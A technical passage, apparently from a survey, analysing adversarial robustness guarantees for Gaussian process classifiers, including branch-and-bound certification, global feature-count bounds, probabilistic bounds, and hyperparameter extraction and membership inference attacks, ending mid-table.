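The two-point classifier becomes one-dimensional if only its first feature can change. The training points are then at −1 and 1, and the latent mean is

μ(x) = 2.53 · (e^(−(x−1)²/2) − e^(−(x+1)²/2))

This example starts at x = 2, where the gradient points away from the other class, and allows a change of up to 1.2, so the region is the interval from 0.8 to 3.2. It bounds each exponential by a constant instead of a straight line to keep the arithmetic short.

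Over the whole interval, the exponential for the positive example is at least 0.089, its value at 3.2. The one for the negative example is at most 0.198, its value at 0.8. The latent mean is therefore at least 2.53 × (0.089 − 0.198) ≈ −0.28. This bound is negative, so the lowest variance is the worst case. The same kind of calculation gives a variance of at least 4.0, and the probability of class +1 is at least

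σ(−0.28 / √(1 + π × 4.0/8)) ≈ 0.457

The GPC's actual probability at 3.2 is 0.517. The minimum is between 0.457 and 0.517, which doesn't rule out an adversarial example. The lower bound is loose because it takes one exponential from the left end of the interval and the other from the right end.

Now cut the interval at 2. In the right half, the exponential for the negative example is at most 0.011, so the latent mean is at least 2.53 × (0.089 − 0.011) ≈ 0.20. The worst case is now the highest variance. The two kernel values add up to at least 2.23 and differ by at least 1.95, so

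v ≤ 25 − 2.23²/(2 × 39.39) − 1.95²/(2 × 32.62) ≈ 24.9

and the probability is at least 0.515. (Taking the sum and the difference is the rotation onto eigenvectors, up to a constant factor.) The following table gives the results for the whole interval and both halves.

| Interval | Lowest possible mean | Variance used | Lower bound on the probability | Lowest probability found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
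| 0.8 to 3.2 | −0.28 | 4.0 | 0.457 | 0.517 |
| 0.8 to 2 | 1.03 | 20.4 | 0.585 | 0.628 |
| 2 to 3.2 | 0.20 | 24.9 | 0.515 | 0.517 |

The left half can't contain the minimum, because the probability there never falls below 0.585 and the GPC gives 0.517 at 3.2. The minimum is therefore between 0.515 and 0.517. One split is enough to prove that no change of up to 1.2 flips the decision.

Bounding with straight lines would have made the split unnecessary. A tangent at x = 3.2 for the positive example and a chord for the negative one give a lower bound of 0.22 on the latent mean over the whole interval, which equals the exact minimum.

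With a budget of 2.2, the interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2. GPFGS, the one-step gradient attack, moves right to 4.2 and fails. The bounding procedure again splits the interval at 2 and finds that the mean in the left half could be as low as −0.60, at the input −0.2. The GPC gives class +1 a probability of only 0.44 there, so the procedure has found an adversarial example.

The left half also shows the difficulty with the variance. Constant bounds allow the input to be as close as possible to both training points at once, which would give the left half an impossible minimum variance of −8. The linear programs exclude many such combinations by tying all the kernel values to a common input.

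### More than two classes

With C classes there are C latent values, so the procedure divides a C-dimensional latent space into boxes instead of a line into intervals. Within a box, the softmax link, the usual choice here, gives a class its lowest probability at the corner where that class's latent value is lowest and all the others are highest. Blaas and colleagues bound the Gaussian probability of each box by a product of one-dimensional integrals. They handle one class at a time and take the worst case over the latent values of the classes not yet handled.

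The computation grows exponentially with the number of classes. With 100 intervals per class, three classes need a million boxes in the latent space, and ten classes need 10²⁰.

To prove that the decision is constant across a region, Patanè and colleagues describe a check that compares the lowest probability of the predicted class with the highest probability of every other class. Passing the check proves that the decision is constant, but the check can fail even when it is. Suppose that class A's probability falls as low as 0.45 at one point and class B's rises to 0.46 at another. The check fails, although A may be ahead at both points. Blaas and colleagues point out that bounding the difference between the predicted class and its strongest rival at each point avoids this problem.

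### How long it takes

For a GPC with n training examples and d features, bounding a single box involves:

- a calculation for the mean that takes time proportional to n;
- one convex quadratic program with d + n variables for the highest variance;
- 2n + 1 linear programs with d + n variables for the lowest variance.

Blaas and colleagues trained their two-class GPCs on 1,000 examples. For their digit images, which have 14 × 14 pixels, a single box can therefore require solving 2,001 linear programs with about 1,200 variables each. A tester who only wants to certify a two-class decision doesn't need to solve any of them.

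The number of boxes is a bigger problem, because in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of features that can change. Halving the range of each of 10 pixels produces 1,024 boxes, and doing the same for all 196 pixels produces about 10⁵⁹.

Blaas and colleagues measured running times on a laptop, using 50 images of 3s and 8s. They let the attacker change between 1 and 10 pixels, chosen with SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive patches in an image. They computed π_max with a tolerance of 0.025. When each pixel could change by 0.125 in either direction, a quarter of its full range in total, the computation took a few seconds on average for 10 pixels. When each could change by 0.25 in either direction, the average time rose steeply beyond seven pixels, from under 5 seconds to almost 250. Reducing the tolerance had less effect on the time. With five pixels and a tolerance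 of 0.01, the average was still under 2 seconds.

These times make the method practical for tables with about a dozen features, or for an attacker who can change one small patch of an image. It can't certify a whole image against an attack on every pixel unless the first few boxes happen to be enough. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, can give guarantees for any classifier. But as Patanè and colleagues note, those guarantees apply to a smoothed version of the classifier, whereas branch and bound certifies the GPC itself.

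### Where the gradient attack failed

Blaas and colleagues compared their bounds with GPFGS on four inputs, using GPCs with an RBF kernel, a probit link and the Laplace approximation. They gradually increased γ and recorded the value at which each method first found an adversarial example. The bounds had a tolerance of 0.02.

| Input | Features that could change | Branch and bound | GPFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
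| A point from synthetic data | 2 | found one | failed |
| A message from the spam data | 11 | found one | found one |
| A handwritten 8 | 10 pixels picked by SIFT | found one | failed |
| A handwritten 3 | the 3 pixels with the shortest lengthscales | found one | failed |

On the digits, GPFGS failed even at γ = 1, which lets each chosen pixel take any value. On the synthetic data, the gradient pointed away from the decision boundary, so no step size could have worked. GPFGS succeeded on the spam message because the GPC was almost linear around it.

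The experiment shows that GPFGS can miss adversarial examples, but it gives little evidence of how often, because Blaas and colleagues selected the four inputs. They also rewrote GPFGS from the original code. If that code had the same sign error as the published rule, the error would explain one of the two failures on digits. A stronger comparison would include PGD from several starting points and a straight-line search towards the other class. Both take far less computation than branch and bound, so a tester could run them first and compute bounds only for inputs where they find no adversarial example.

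### Measuring a feature's effect over a wider range

The same bounds can show the direction in which a feature affects the decision when it changes by more than a tiny amount. Blaas and colleagues compute π_max and π_min over two intervals, one where the feature can only rise by up to γ and one where it can only fall by up to γ. Their score is the difference in π_max between the two intervals plus the difference in π_min. A positive score means that raising the feature favours class +1.

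At x = 2 on the one-dimensional classifier, the score is about −0.15 for γ = 0.5, because a small step to the right moves the input away from the positive training point. For γ = 3, the score is (0.63 − 0.75) + (0.50 − 0.25) = +0.13. It is positive because the longer left interval reaches the negative training point. An attacker who wants class −1 should therefore move left, which can be seen from the score for γ = 3 but not from the score for γ = 0.5.

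Blaas and colleagues saw the same reversal on their synthetic data. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around the input, got the direction of both features wrong. The bound-based score matched LIME for small γ but gave the correct directions for γ = 2. In a test on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, the score highlighted a patch of pixels that would turn a 3 into an 8. Whitening the patch reduced the probability of class 3 from 0.58 to 0.40.

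### Laplace against expectation propagation

Because the method works with any Gaussian approximation, Blaas and colleagues could use it to compare inference methods. They trained GPCs with Laplace and with EP on three two-class data sets, choosing the kernel's settings by maximizing the marginal likelihood for 10, 40 or 100 evaluations. They then computed δ, the full range of the class probability around an input, which is smaller for a more robust model. They did this for 50 randomly chosen test inputs per data set.

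The synthetic data consist of two round clouds of points whose centres are about seven standard deviations apart. The spam data have 11 of the usual 57 features, which Blaas and colleagues say are enough for the same accuracy. Every feature could change in these two data sets, but only the most influential patch found by SIFT could change in the digits.

Blaas and colleagues also measured how far each approximation was from the posterior computed by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method they treated as the gold standard. The table gives the average distances; smaller is better.

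| Data | Robustness with EP | Distance for Laplace | Distance for EP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | about 5 times that of Laplace | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Spam | slightly better than Laplace | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Handwritten 3 against 8 | about 5 times that of Laplace | 0.52 | 0.32 |

On all three data sets, EP was the more robust method and came closer to the sampled posterior. Blaas and colleagues conclude that estimating the posterior more accurately makes a GPC more robust. Patanè and colleagues found the same ordering on four data sets, the fourth of which contains pictures of clothing.

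δ fell as training used more marginal likelihood evaluations, perhaps because the latent mean and variance became better calibrated. Patanè and colleagues also tested sparse approximations and found that, with a fixed number of inducing points, robustness generally increased with the number of training examples.

The distances rank the methods correctly but don't predict how much more robust one is than another. Laplace's distance was 7.4 times EP's on the synthetic data and 1.6 times EP's on the digits, yet EP was about five times as robust on both. Blaas and colleagues don't define the distance they used, so it is hard to tell whether a gap of 0.2 is large.

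### Why expectation propagation can look more robust

Blaas and colleagues attribute the result to Laplace's local fit around the posterior's peak, which is generally less accurate than EP's global fit. Kuss and Rasmussen showed that the local fit gives latent means that are too small, which makes Laplace's predictions underconfident.

Underconfidence can make δ larger or smaller. In the extreme case, a classifier that gave every input a probability of one half would have a δ of zero. But Kuss and Rasmussen's single training example, where the latent mean is 1.85 with Laplace and 3.91 with EP, shows that the effect can go either way. With an RBF kernel, the mean at another input is ρ times the mean at the example, and the variance is 25 − ρ²(25 − v). Here ρ is the kernel value between the two inputs divided by the prior variance of 25, and v is the variance at the example. The closed formula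 then gives the class probabilities.

| Distance from the example, in lengthscales | Probability with Laplace | Probability with EP | Drop with Laplace | Drop with EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.88 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

An attacker changes the probability less with EP if they can move the input by half a lengthscale, but more if they can move it by two. In both cases the inference methods differ by much less than a factor of five.

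The gap can be much larger when many training examples support the same class. The class probability is then close to 1 with EP, where the link function is almost flat. Suppose that μ/√(1 + v) is 3 with EP and 1.5 with Laplace, and that the attacker can reduce either value by a sixth. The probability then falls from 0.999 to 0.994 with EP and from 0.933 to 0.894 with Laplace, a drop about eight times as large.

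Close to the decision boundary, the order reverses, and the probability changes more with EP than with Laplace. For example, if the attacker can move that ratio from 0.3 to −0.3 with EP and from 0.15 to −0.15 with Laplace, the probability changes by 0.24 with EP and by 0.12 with Laplace.

This account fits the three data sets fairly well. EP had a large advantage on the synthetic data, where the classes are so far apart that nearly all the test inputs lie deep inside one of them. Its advantage was smallest on Spam, where the classes are harder to separate and more inputs lie near the boundary. But the account is inferred from the formulas, and Blaas and colleagues didn't test it.

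### Accuracy, confidence and the choice of settings

If this account is right, a method can have a smaller δ partly because it is more confident. EP is both more accurate and more confident than Laplace, so comparing the two can't show which property reduced δ. Variational methods could separate the two effects, because they tend to be slightly overconfident. If a variational GPC had a smaller δ than one based on the exact posterior, confidence would be the better explanation.

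The fivefold difference could also come from the kernel's settings, either alone or together with the approximation. Each inference method estimates the marginal likelihood differently, so maximizing the estimate can lead to different lengthscales and signal variances. With only 10 evaluations, one method may also end up further from its optimum than the other. Using identical settings for both methods would isolate the effect of the approximation, though it wouldn't reflect how people use GPCs.

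A smaller δ doesn't mean fewer adversarial examples. In the two-point classifier, symmetry puts the decision boundary in the same place under Laplace and EP, so an attacker needs the same change to the input to flip the decision, regardless of which method has the smaller δ. To compare decisions, Blaas and colleagues would have had to report the largest γ at which each GPC's decision stays the same. The lower bound on the latent mean could provide most of that with little computation.

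The data are also limited. The 2020 comparison covers 50 inputs from each of three data sets, with at most 11 features changing in the two tabular sets and a single patch in the images. Bortolussi and colleagues found a similar ordering in Bayesian neural networks, but this adds little evidence because they compared how often particular attacks failed.

Blaas and colleagues used the sampled posterior only as a benchmark, but their method could also have certified it. A sampler draws many sets of latent values at the training inputs, and for each set the latent value at a new input has a Gaussian distribution. The prediction is then a mixture of Gaussians, which they say the method can handle with a trivial extension. A direct test of whether accurate inference makes a GPC robust would compute δ and the largest safe γ for Laplace, EP, a variational method and the sampled posterior, with the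 same kernel settings and test inputs. If it does, the sampled posterior should do best on both measures.

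## Bounds that hold for the whole input space or with a stated probability

Branch and bound certifies a GPC around one input at a time, so an operator has to repeat it for every new input. Smith and colleagues instead compute a bound that holds across the whole input space. It is a lower bound on the number of features an attacker must change to turn a confident decision into the opposite confident decision. On small problems the bound is usually two or three, and on spam it is one, which offers no protection. *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples* (2024) gives an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability describes the model's uncertainty and can be very different from a real attacker's success rate.

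### What the adversarial bound promises

The adversarial bound applies to a two-class GPC with an RBF kernel and the Laplace approximation. Every feature must stay within a known range, which Smith and colleagues scale to between 0 and 1. The attacker may know everything about the model and set a few features to any values in that range.

The two thresholds for a confident decision are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training points' latent means. The method produces a number L such that, for any input, changing fewer than L features cannot move the latent mean from one threshold to the other.

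The calculation ignores the latent variance. Smith and colleagues argue that the bound still covers predictions that use the variance, because averaging pulls probabilities towards one half and so makes changes in probability smaller. This doesn't hold for every change. If the latent mean stays at 2 while the variance falls from 20 to 5, the probability rises from 0.66 to 0.76. The argument does work for a jump between thresholds on opposite sides of one half, such as 95% and 5%, because the latent mean must be at least as far from zero to reach either threshold when there is variance as when there is none.

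### The largest change along one feature

The derivation starts from the latent mean as a weighted sum, μ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ). An RBF kernel is a product with one factor per feature, so it splits into a factor for feature j and a factor for all the other features, written r:

k(x, xᵢ) = g(xⱼ, xᵢⱼ) · k(r, rᵢ)

Here g is an RBF kernel on a single feature with signal variance 1. If the attacker moves feature j from u to u′ and leaves the rest alone, the latent mean changes by

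Σᵢ wᵢ [g(u′, xᵢⱼ) − g(u, xᵢⱼ)] k(r, rᵢ)

The start u and the end u′ are the same for every training example. Smith and colleagues drop this requirement and let each example have the start and end that raise its term most. The weighted bracket then becomes a constant βᵢ, equal to |wᵢ| times the difference between the highest and lowest values of g in the permitted range. The change can't exceed Σᵢ βᵢ k(r, rᵢ), which depends only on the features that the attacker did not change.

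Suppose both features of the two-point classifier range from −1 to 1. Moving the first feature from −1 to 1 is the best choice for both training points. The bound is 4.37, which equals the change between the training points, from −2.19 to 2.19.

The bound for the second feature is looser because it adds the largest contributions of the two examples, which no single move can produce together. The positive example contributes most when the feature moves from 1 to 0, and the negative example when it moves from 0 to 1. The bound reaches 1.21 at x₁ = 0, but the largest change the second feature can cause is 0.86.

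### Finding the peak of a sum of kernels

The next step is to find the highest value of Σᵢ βᵢ k(r, rᵢ) over all possible values of the other features. Smith and colleagues evaluate the sum on a regular grid and then allow for a peak between grid points. With spacing s and d remaining features, no point is further than s√d/2 from the grid. A sum of RBF kernels with positive weights falls away from its peak no faster than a single kernel does, so

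highest value ≤ (highest value on the grid) / exp(−s²d/8ℓ²)

With a spacing of 0.5, this raises the two-point classifier's 1.21 to 1.25.

In many dimensions, a grid has too many points to search. For images with 43 pixels, three grid values for each of the 42 remaining pixels already give about 10²⁰ points. Smith and colleagues therefore project the training points onto a few principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and search there. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so no kernel value decreases. The peak in the smaller space is therefore at least as high as the real one, so the bound remains valid, though it may be loose.

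### Slicing the range to tighten the bound

The bound can be very loose because it uses a separate start and end point for each training example. Smith and colleagues describe four kernels in a row, each with weight 1 and hardly overlapping. Moving along the row can raise the mean by about 1, but the bound adds up four separate increases and gives 4.

To tighten the bound, they divide the range of feature j into S slices and bound each possible path separately. A path may start in a slice, end in it, cross it completely, or stay within it. When a path crosses a whole slice, the bound uses the change in each example's kernel from one edge to the other, which includes any fall as well as any rise. In the four-kernel case, three slices reduce the bound for a path from the first slice to the last from 4 to less than 1.5. On the two-point classifier, four equal slices reduce the second feature's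 bound from 1.21 to 1.00, and thinner slices bring it towards the true value of 0.86.

Slicing can make some βᵢ negative, but the projection argument needs positive weights. Setting the negative weights to zero would give a valid but loose bound. Smith and colleagues instead pair each negative kernel with a nearby positive one and replace both with a single positive kernel, centred at the peak of their sum and with the same height as that peak.

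The replacement is never lower than the pair. Dividing both by the pair's positive kernel turns the pair into 1 minus an exponential, which curves downwards, and the replacement into an exponential, which curves upwards. The two curves touch at the peak with the same slope, so the pair can't rise above the replacement.

The number of paths grows with S². On a credit-approval data set, going from one slice to 100 lowered the bound on the largest effect of a single feature from 2.48 to 1.88 and raised the running time from 49 to 335 seconds. Six slices gave a bound of 2.08, which is less than the 2.132 between the thresholds and so proved that changing one feature could not move an input from one threshold to the other. Going to 100 slices tightened the bound but did not come close to proving the same for two features. To save time, Smith and colleagues first run a coarse pass and then use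 more slices only on the features with the largest bounds, a method they call enhancement.

### From one feature to several

Each single-feature bound holds from any starting point, including one that the attacker has already changed, so the effect of changing several features is at most the sum of their bounds. Sorting the bounds from largest to smallest and adding them until the total reaches t gives L.

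The sum is loose because each feature's worst case may occur at a different place. Slicing along two features at once would tighten it, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In a 2019 preprint, Smith and colleagues did this for a problem with three features, where the classes were two overlapping clouds of 100 training points each. By their bound, changing any two features moves the latent mean by at most 3.94, just short of the 3.97 between the thresholds, so an attacker must change all three. In a million random changes to two features, the latent mean moved by at most 3.49.

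The same preprint shows how much enhancement can matter. On digits reduced to 3 × 3 pixels, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, the thresholds were 0.532 apart. The first bound for one pixel was 0.988, too large to rule out a confident misclassification. Enhancement lowered it to 0.509, which is less than the gap between the thresholds, so a confident misclassification requires changing at least two pixels. The largest effect among a million random one-pixel changes was 0.246, less than half the final bound. However, the classifier was only 72% accurate, which is probably too low for most people to want to deploy it.

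### Accuracies and bounds

The following table gives the minimum number of features in the main experiments of Smith and colleagues, which compared the GPC with logistic regression. The minimum is easy to compute for logistic regression because its latent value is linear.

| Data | Features | Training examples | GPC accuracy, % | Minimum for the GPC | Minimum for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
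| Synthetic, three clusters | 8 | 50 | 96 | 2 | – |
| Digits, 3 against 5 | 43 | 100 | over 80 | 3 | 2 |
| Credit approval | 14 | 100 | fairly high | 3 | 1 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 100 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Spam | 57 | 100 | over 85 | 1 | 1 |
| Digits, 0 against 1 | 475 | 1,000 | up to 100 | up to 76 | – |

These results are for favourable lengthscales, not for one setting chosen in advance. On the digits 3 and 5, Smith and colleagues call the GPC more robust and more accurate than logistic regression, whose accuracy they give as about 70%. But the preprint also reports 84.5% for logistic regression with a particular level of regularization, on what looks like the same task. The gap in accuracy may therefore be due more to the regularization than to the difference between the two kinds of model.

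The digits 0 and 1 give the strongest results, but these results depend heavily on the lengthscale. All four classifiers in the next table use four inducing points.

| Lengthscale | Accuracy, % | Minimum number of pixels | Distance between thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 76 | 4.9 |
| 21.5 | 100 | 44 | 3.5 |
| 46.4 | 99.0 | 58 | 2.5 |

Smith and colleagues also attacked a classifier of zeros and ones with a lengthscale of 4 and a signal variance of 202, both fitted by maximum likelihood. Its proven minimum was only three pixels. The 76-pixel guarantee was for a lengthscale picked from a range, and the usual fitting procedure may not find a similar lengthscale.

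This attack modifies JSMA, because setting a pixel to its extreme value often moved the image away from all the training data. It still chooses the pixel with the largest gradient, but searches that pixel's whole range for the value that changes the mean most. Among 470 confidently classified test images, some needed only five changed pixels, so the true minimum for this classifier is three, four or five.

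That is a close match, but the bound covers every possible image, including meaningless pixel patterns. Ordinary digits may need more changes than the bound guarantees, because a single weak spot far from any real image can lower the guarantee for every image.

### What makes the bound tighter

On most of the data sets, a longer lengthscale gave a stronger guarantee, because the latent mean then changes less with each feature, but it often reduced accuracy. On the synthetic clusters, the classifier performed worst at the lengthscales with the best guarantees. The banknote data were an exception, since the shortest lengthscale was both accurate and more robust than intermediate ones.

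Sparse approximations also help, because fewer kernels in the sum mean fewer separate worst cases to add up. Smith and colleagues say the bound depends quite a lot on these approximations. On the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training examples and a lengthscale of 1, two inducing points gave a minimum of three pixels and 78% accuracy. Five inducing points raised the accuracy to over 90% but lowered the minimum to two pixels.

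On credit approval, with 400 training examples and a lengthscale of 2, the accuracy hardly changed but the bound collapsed:

| Inducing points | Accuracy, % | Distance between thresholds | Largest effect of one feature | Minimum number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 | 2.28 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 | 2.13 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 6 | 82 | 1.94 | 2.64 | 1 |
| 8 | 82 | 1.44 | 23.22 | 1 |
| 10 | 82 | 1.33 | 70.77 | 1 |

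The jump from 2.64 to 23.22 is suspicious. In a full GPC with the Laplace approximation, each training example's weight is at most 1 in absolute value, but the weights of inducing points have no such limit. Two inducing points close together can receive very large weights of opposite sign. These nearly cancel in the latent mean, but their magnitudes add up in the bound. This would explain the jump, though Smith and colleagues don't report the weights.

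They tested five million pairs of inputs that differed in one to three features. With two inducing points, the search suggested a minimum of three features, one more than the bound proves. In the other rows it agreed with the bound, and they conclude that the classifier is vulnerable in those rows and the bound isn't excessively loose. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because with a threshold distance of 1.44 the count is 1 whether the largest true effect is 1.5 or 23.

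Using fewer inducing points doesn't always help. When Smith and colleagues separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using between 4 and 128 inducing points, the minimum reached two pixels only with 128. They suggest that the placement of the points is partly responsible. The guarantee applies only to the sparse classifier it was computed for, so a guarantee computed with four inducing points doesn't cover an operator who then deploys the full model.

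Smith and colleagues did not try the other obvious way to tighten the bound, which is to limit the weights of the GPC. Shrinking all the weights equally would not change L, because halving every weight halves both each feature's effect and the distance between the thresholds. A useful limit would have to reduce the largest weights without shrinking the rest.

### Other kernels

The derivation relies on splitting the kernel into one factor per feature, which the RBF kernel allows but most others don't. Smith and colleagues work around this by approximating the target kernel with a weighted sum of RBF kernels of different lengthscales. They build one sum that is never below the target kernel and another that is never above it, and use whichever gives the worse case for each term. The target kernel must depend only on the Euclidean distance between inputs. The approximation has to hold only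 up to the longest distance in the input space. Over unlimited distances, the RBF kernels would decay too fast to match a kernel with heavier tails.

They tried this on the Laplacian kernel, which they call exponential, using seven RBF kernels and 300 digit images shrunk to 35 pixels each. The RBF classifier was 74% accurate and its thresholds were 2.44 apart. Changing one pixel could move the latent mean by at most 1.88, so an attacker must change at least two pixels to move it from one threshold to the other. The Laplacian classifier was 76.5% accurate and its thresholds were 3.18 apart, but its bound for one pixel was 5.74, which is too large to rule out a one-pixel attack.

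Smith and colleagues mainly blame the steepness of the Laplacian latent mean, and only partly the approximation. Their experiment, which they describe as brief, can't separate the two causes. A damaging one-pixel attack on the Laplacian classifier would have shown that the weakness is real.

### A bound on the probability of success

*Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples* gives an upper bound on the probability that an attack on a GPC succeeds. The bound depends on the size of the perturbation, the kernel, and the distance between the two closest training examples with different labels. It holds for any data distribution, so the probability comes from the Gaussian process, which gives the latent value at each input a distribution, and not from a random choice of test inputs.

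A small calculation with the same three ingredients illustrates what such a probability means, though it is not the paper's theorem. It uses exact regression with a signal variance of 1 on two training points, labelled +1 and −1, that are two units apart. The attacker starts at the positive point and moves straight towards the negative one. The table gives the probability that the latent value at the new input is negative.

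| Lengthscale | Move of 0.5 | Move of 0.75 | Move of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The probability rises with the size of the move and falls as the lengthscale grows. If the two training points were closer together, the same move would take the input further towards the boundary.

A deployed GPC, however, decides by the sign of the latent mean, not by a random draw of the latent value. That sign changes at the midpoint for all three lengthscales, so an attacker who moves 0.75 always fails, and one who moves slightly more than 1 towards the other point always succeeds. The table's 0.04 and 0.38 describe uncertainty about the true latent function. They would be success rates only if the system drew a new function for each query, and then the attacker could try again. At a success rate of 0.06 per attempt, the probability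 of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is about 0.7.

The paper reports that experiments on ImageNet agree with the bound, and that changing the kernel's parameters changes the bound. Such experiments are useful for catching mistakes, but they can't show that the bound is tight unless the measured rates come close to it, and a stronger attack could always raise those rates.

A real attacker can break several of the assumptions behind a bound of this kind. They can make a larger change than the bound allows. They can also study the model before choosing the input and the direction of the change, whereas the probability at one altered input doesn't measure the chance that some input in a whole region fails. The probability is only as good as the prior and the kernel, and the attacker may have information that the model lacks. The bound also depends on the distance between the closest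 pair of differently labelled examples, which one mislabelled near-duplicate in the training data can reduce almost to zero.

### Which attacker each guarantee leaves out

Branch and bound, as used by Blaas and colleagues, gives a guarantee for one input. The other two guarantees cover more inputs but are weaker for each one.

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it rules out | Attackers it leaves out |
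|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound | every point in a region around one chosen input | any change of decision | those who start from another input or leave the region |
| Adversarial bound | every input in the permitted range, with fewer than L features changed by any amount | a jump from one confident decision to the opposite one | those who change many features slightly, start from a borderline input or need only an uncertain mistake |
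| Probabilistic bound | perturbations up to a stated size, under the model's own probabilities | nothing for certain | those who can retry, search for the worst case or exploit a wrong model |

The adversarial bound does not cover an attack that shifts every pixel of an image by a hundredth, because it applies only when a few pixels change. Branch and bound covers this attack in principle, but it rarely finishes when so many pixels can vary. The adversarial bound is better suited than branch and bound to an attack that puts a sticker on a road sign, because the sticker changes a few pixels by a lot and nobody knows in advance which image the camera will take.

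The values used to compute the adversarial bound can also cover attacks that need only a low-confidence misclassification. On credit approval with four inducing points, changing one feature can move the latent mean by at most 1.88, so no single false entry can reverse a decision whose latent mean is further than that from zero. This guarantee would cover few applicants, because 90% of the training points have latent means within a range 2.13 wide. An operator could still use this quick check first and run branch and bound only on the inputs that fail it.

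All of these guarantees take the training data as given, so none of them limits what an attacker can do by tampering with that data before training. Smith and colleagues state that both the training examples and the fitted settings must come from trusted data.

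## Extracting or corrupting what the classifier was trained on

An attacker who can only query a GPC can often tell what kind of kernel it uses. Grosse, Smith and Backes found that a GPC with a long lengthscale tends to reveal that lengthscale, while one with a short lengthscale tends to reveal which examples were in its training set. An attacker who can add training examples may need only one to five to change the decision on a chosen input.

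### Estimating the lengthscale

To estimate a lengthscale, the attacker trains trial GPCs at many lengthscales and picks the one whose outputs are closest to the victim's. Grosse, Smith and Backes tested this on the GPCs from their evasion experiments. For a victim with lengthscale ℓ, they trained 50 trial models, starting at ℓ/2 and rising in steps of ℓ/50. They compared each trial model's outputs with the victim's on inputs that neither had seen in training. The table shows where the difference was smallest.

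| Attacker's training data | Long lengthscale | Short lengthscale |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the victim's | at ℓ | at ℓ |
| Half the same | around ℓ on most tasks, near 1.5ℓ on Android malware, no clear minimum on house numbers and spam | near ℓ on banknotes and 9 against 1, at ℓ/2 on several others, including house numbers |
| No overlap | on average above ℓ | no minimum, except above ℓ on the two digit tasks |

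The paper reports an error of 0.006ℓ to 0.008ℓ for long lengthscales, but the errors in its own examples are about ten times larger. The attack estimated 17.28 for a lengthscale of 16 and 2.16 for a lengthscale of 2, an error of 8% in both cases. Among the short lengthscales, it estimated only the one for 9 against 1 well, giving 1.04 for a true value of 1.

The design also helps the attacker, because the trial lengthscales are centred on the true value. Picking one of them at random would give an average error of only 25%, but a real attacker would have to search a much wider range. On house numbers, the outputs hardly depended on the trial lengthscale when half the data overlapped, so a close estimate there may be luck.

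Grosse, Smith and Backes suggest that long lengthscales are easier to extract because they are less sensitive to small changes in the data. The kernel formula supports this. Suppose the nearest training example to a test input is 1 away in the victim's data and 1.5 away in the attacker's. At a lengthscale of 0.5, the kernel value in the attacker's model is about one-twelfth of the value in the victim's, so the difference in data hides any effect of the lengthscale. At a lengthscale of 4, it is only 4% smaller.

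### Recognizing the kernel

An RBF kernel brings the latent mean close to zero far from the training data, so the class probability there is about one half. The attack uses this in two steps:

1. Query an input of all zeros and one of all ones. If the output is close to 0.5, conclude that the kernel is RBF.
2. Otherwise, query a batch of ordinary inputs. Average the outputs above 0.5 and those below 0.5 separately. If the two averages are more than 0.7 apart, conclude that the kernel is polynomial, and if not, that it is linear.

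The second step assumes that a linear kernel is less confident. Grosse, Smith and Backes chose the threshold of 0.7 using a credit data set. They had dropped this data set from the main study because accuracy on it varied by 10% depending on how they split it into training and test data.

The attack identified the kernel in most cases, usually with as few as 10 inputs in the second step. It misidentified a linear kernel as polynomial on three tasks, where the linear kernel fitted the data well and gave confident predictions. On the spam task, it misidentified a polynomial kernel as RBF. On some banknote and house-number models, it identified the RBF kernel only when the inputs had every feature set to 10 or −10, and a simple range check would block such inputs.

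The banknote data have four features, so if each runs from 0 to 1, no two inputs are more than 2 apart. With a lengthscale of 2, the kernel value between them never falls below 61% of its maximum, so no permitted input is far from the data. An input with every feature set to 10 is outside that range and at least 18 away from every training example.

The first step can also misidentify other kernels as RBF. A linear kernel without a constant term gives a latent mean of exactly zero for an input of all zeros, so an output of 0.5 there doesn't rule it out. Other kernels that decay with distance, such as the Laplacian, would also pass as RBF. The experiment included only RBF, linear and polynomial kernels.

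The choice of queries matters a lot. In an earlier version of the paper, the attacker trained GPCs with different kernels and compared their outputs with the victim's on ordinary test inputs. This mostly failed to identify the kernel, even when the attacker had the victim's training data.

### Telling whether an example was in the training set

Membership inference can seriously breach privacy. If a hospital trains a GPC on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training set reveals the diagnosis.

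An attacker can use the latent variance to infer whether an input was in the training set, because the variance is low near training examples. The next table shows the latent variance of the two-point classifier at one of its training points and at an input outside its training set.

| Lengthscale | At (1, 0), a training point | At (0.5, 0.5), not a training point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.1 | 25.0 |
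| 2 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

A simple variance threshold separates the two points at the short lengthscale. At the long lengthscale, both have low variance, and an attacker would need many known examples to learn where to set the threshold.

Grosse, Smith and Backes gave the attacker that advantage. They collected a GPC's outputs for many examples, labelled each example as a training example or not, and held back 50. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the rest to predict membership. They also tried neural networks, single decision trees and AdaBoost, but random forests did best. The attacker saw the class probability, the variance, both, or the latent mean.

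The attack failed on every dataset except the two malware sets when it used only the class probability and the lengthscale was long. The results below are for attacks that used both the probability and the variance, or the latent mean.

| Data | Short lengthscale | Long lengthscale |
|---|---|---|
| Banknotes and spam | failed | failed |
| Handwritten digits | succeeded | failed |
| House numbers | succeeded | succeeded |
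| PDF and Android malware | weaker or failed | succeeded |

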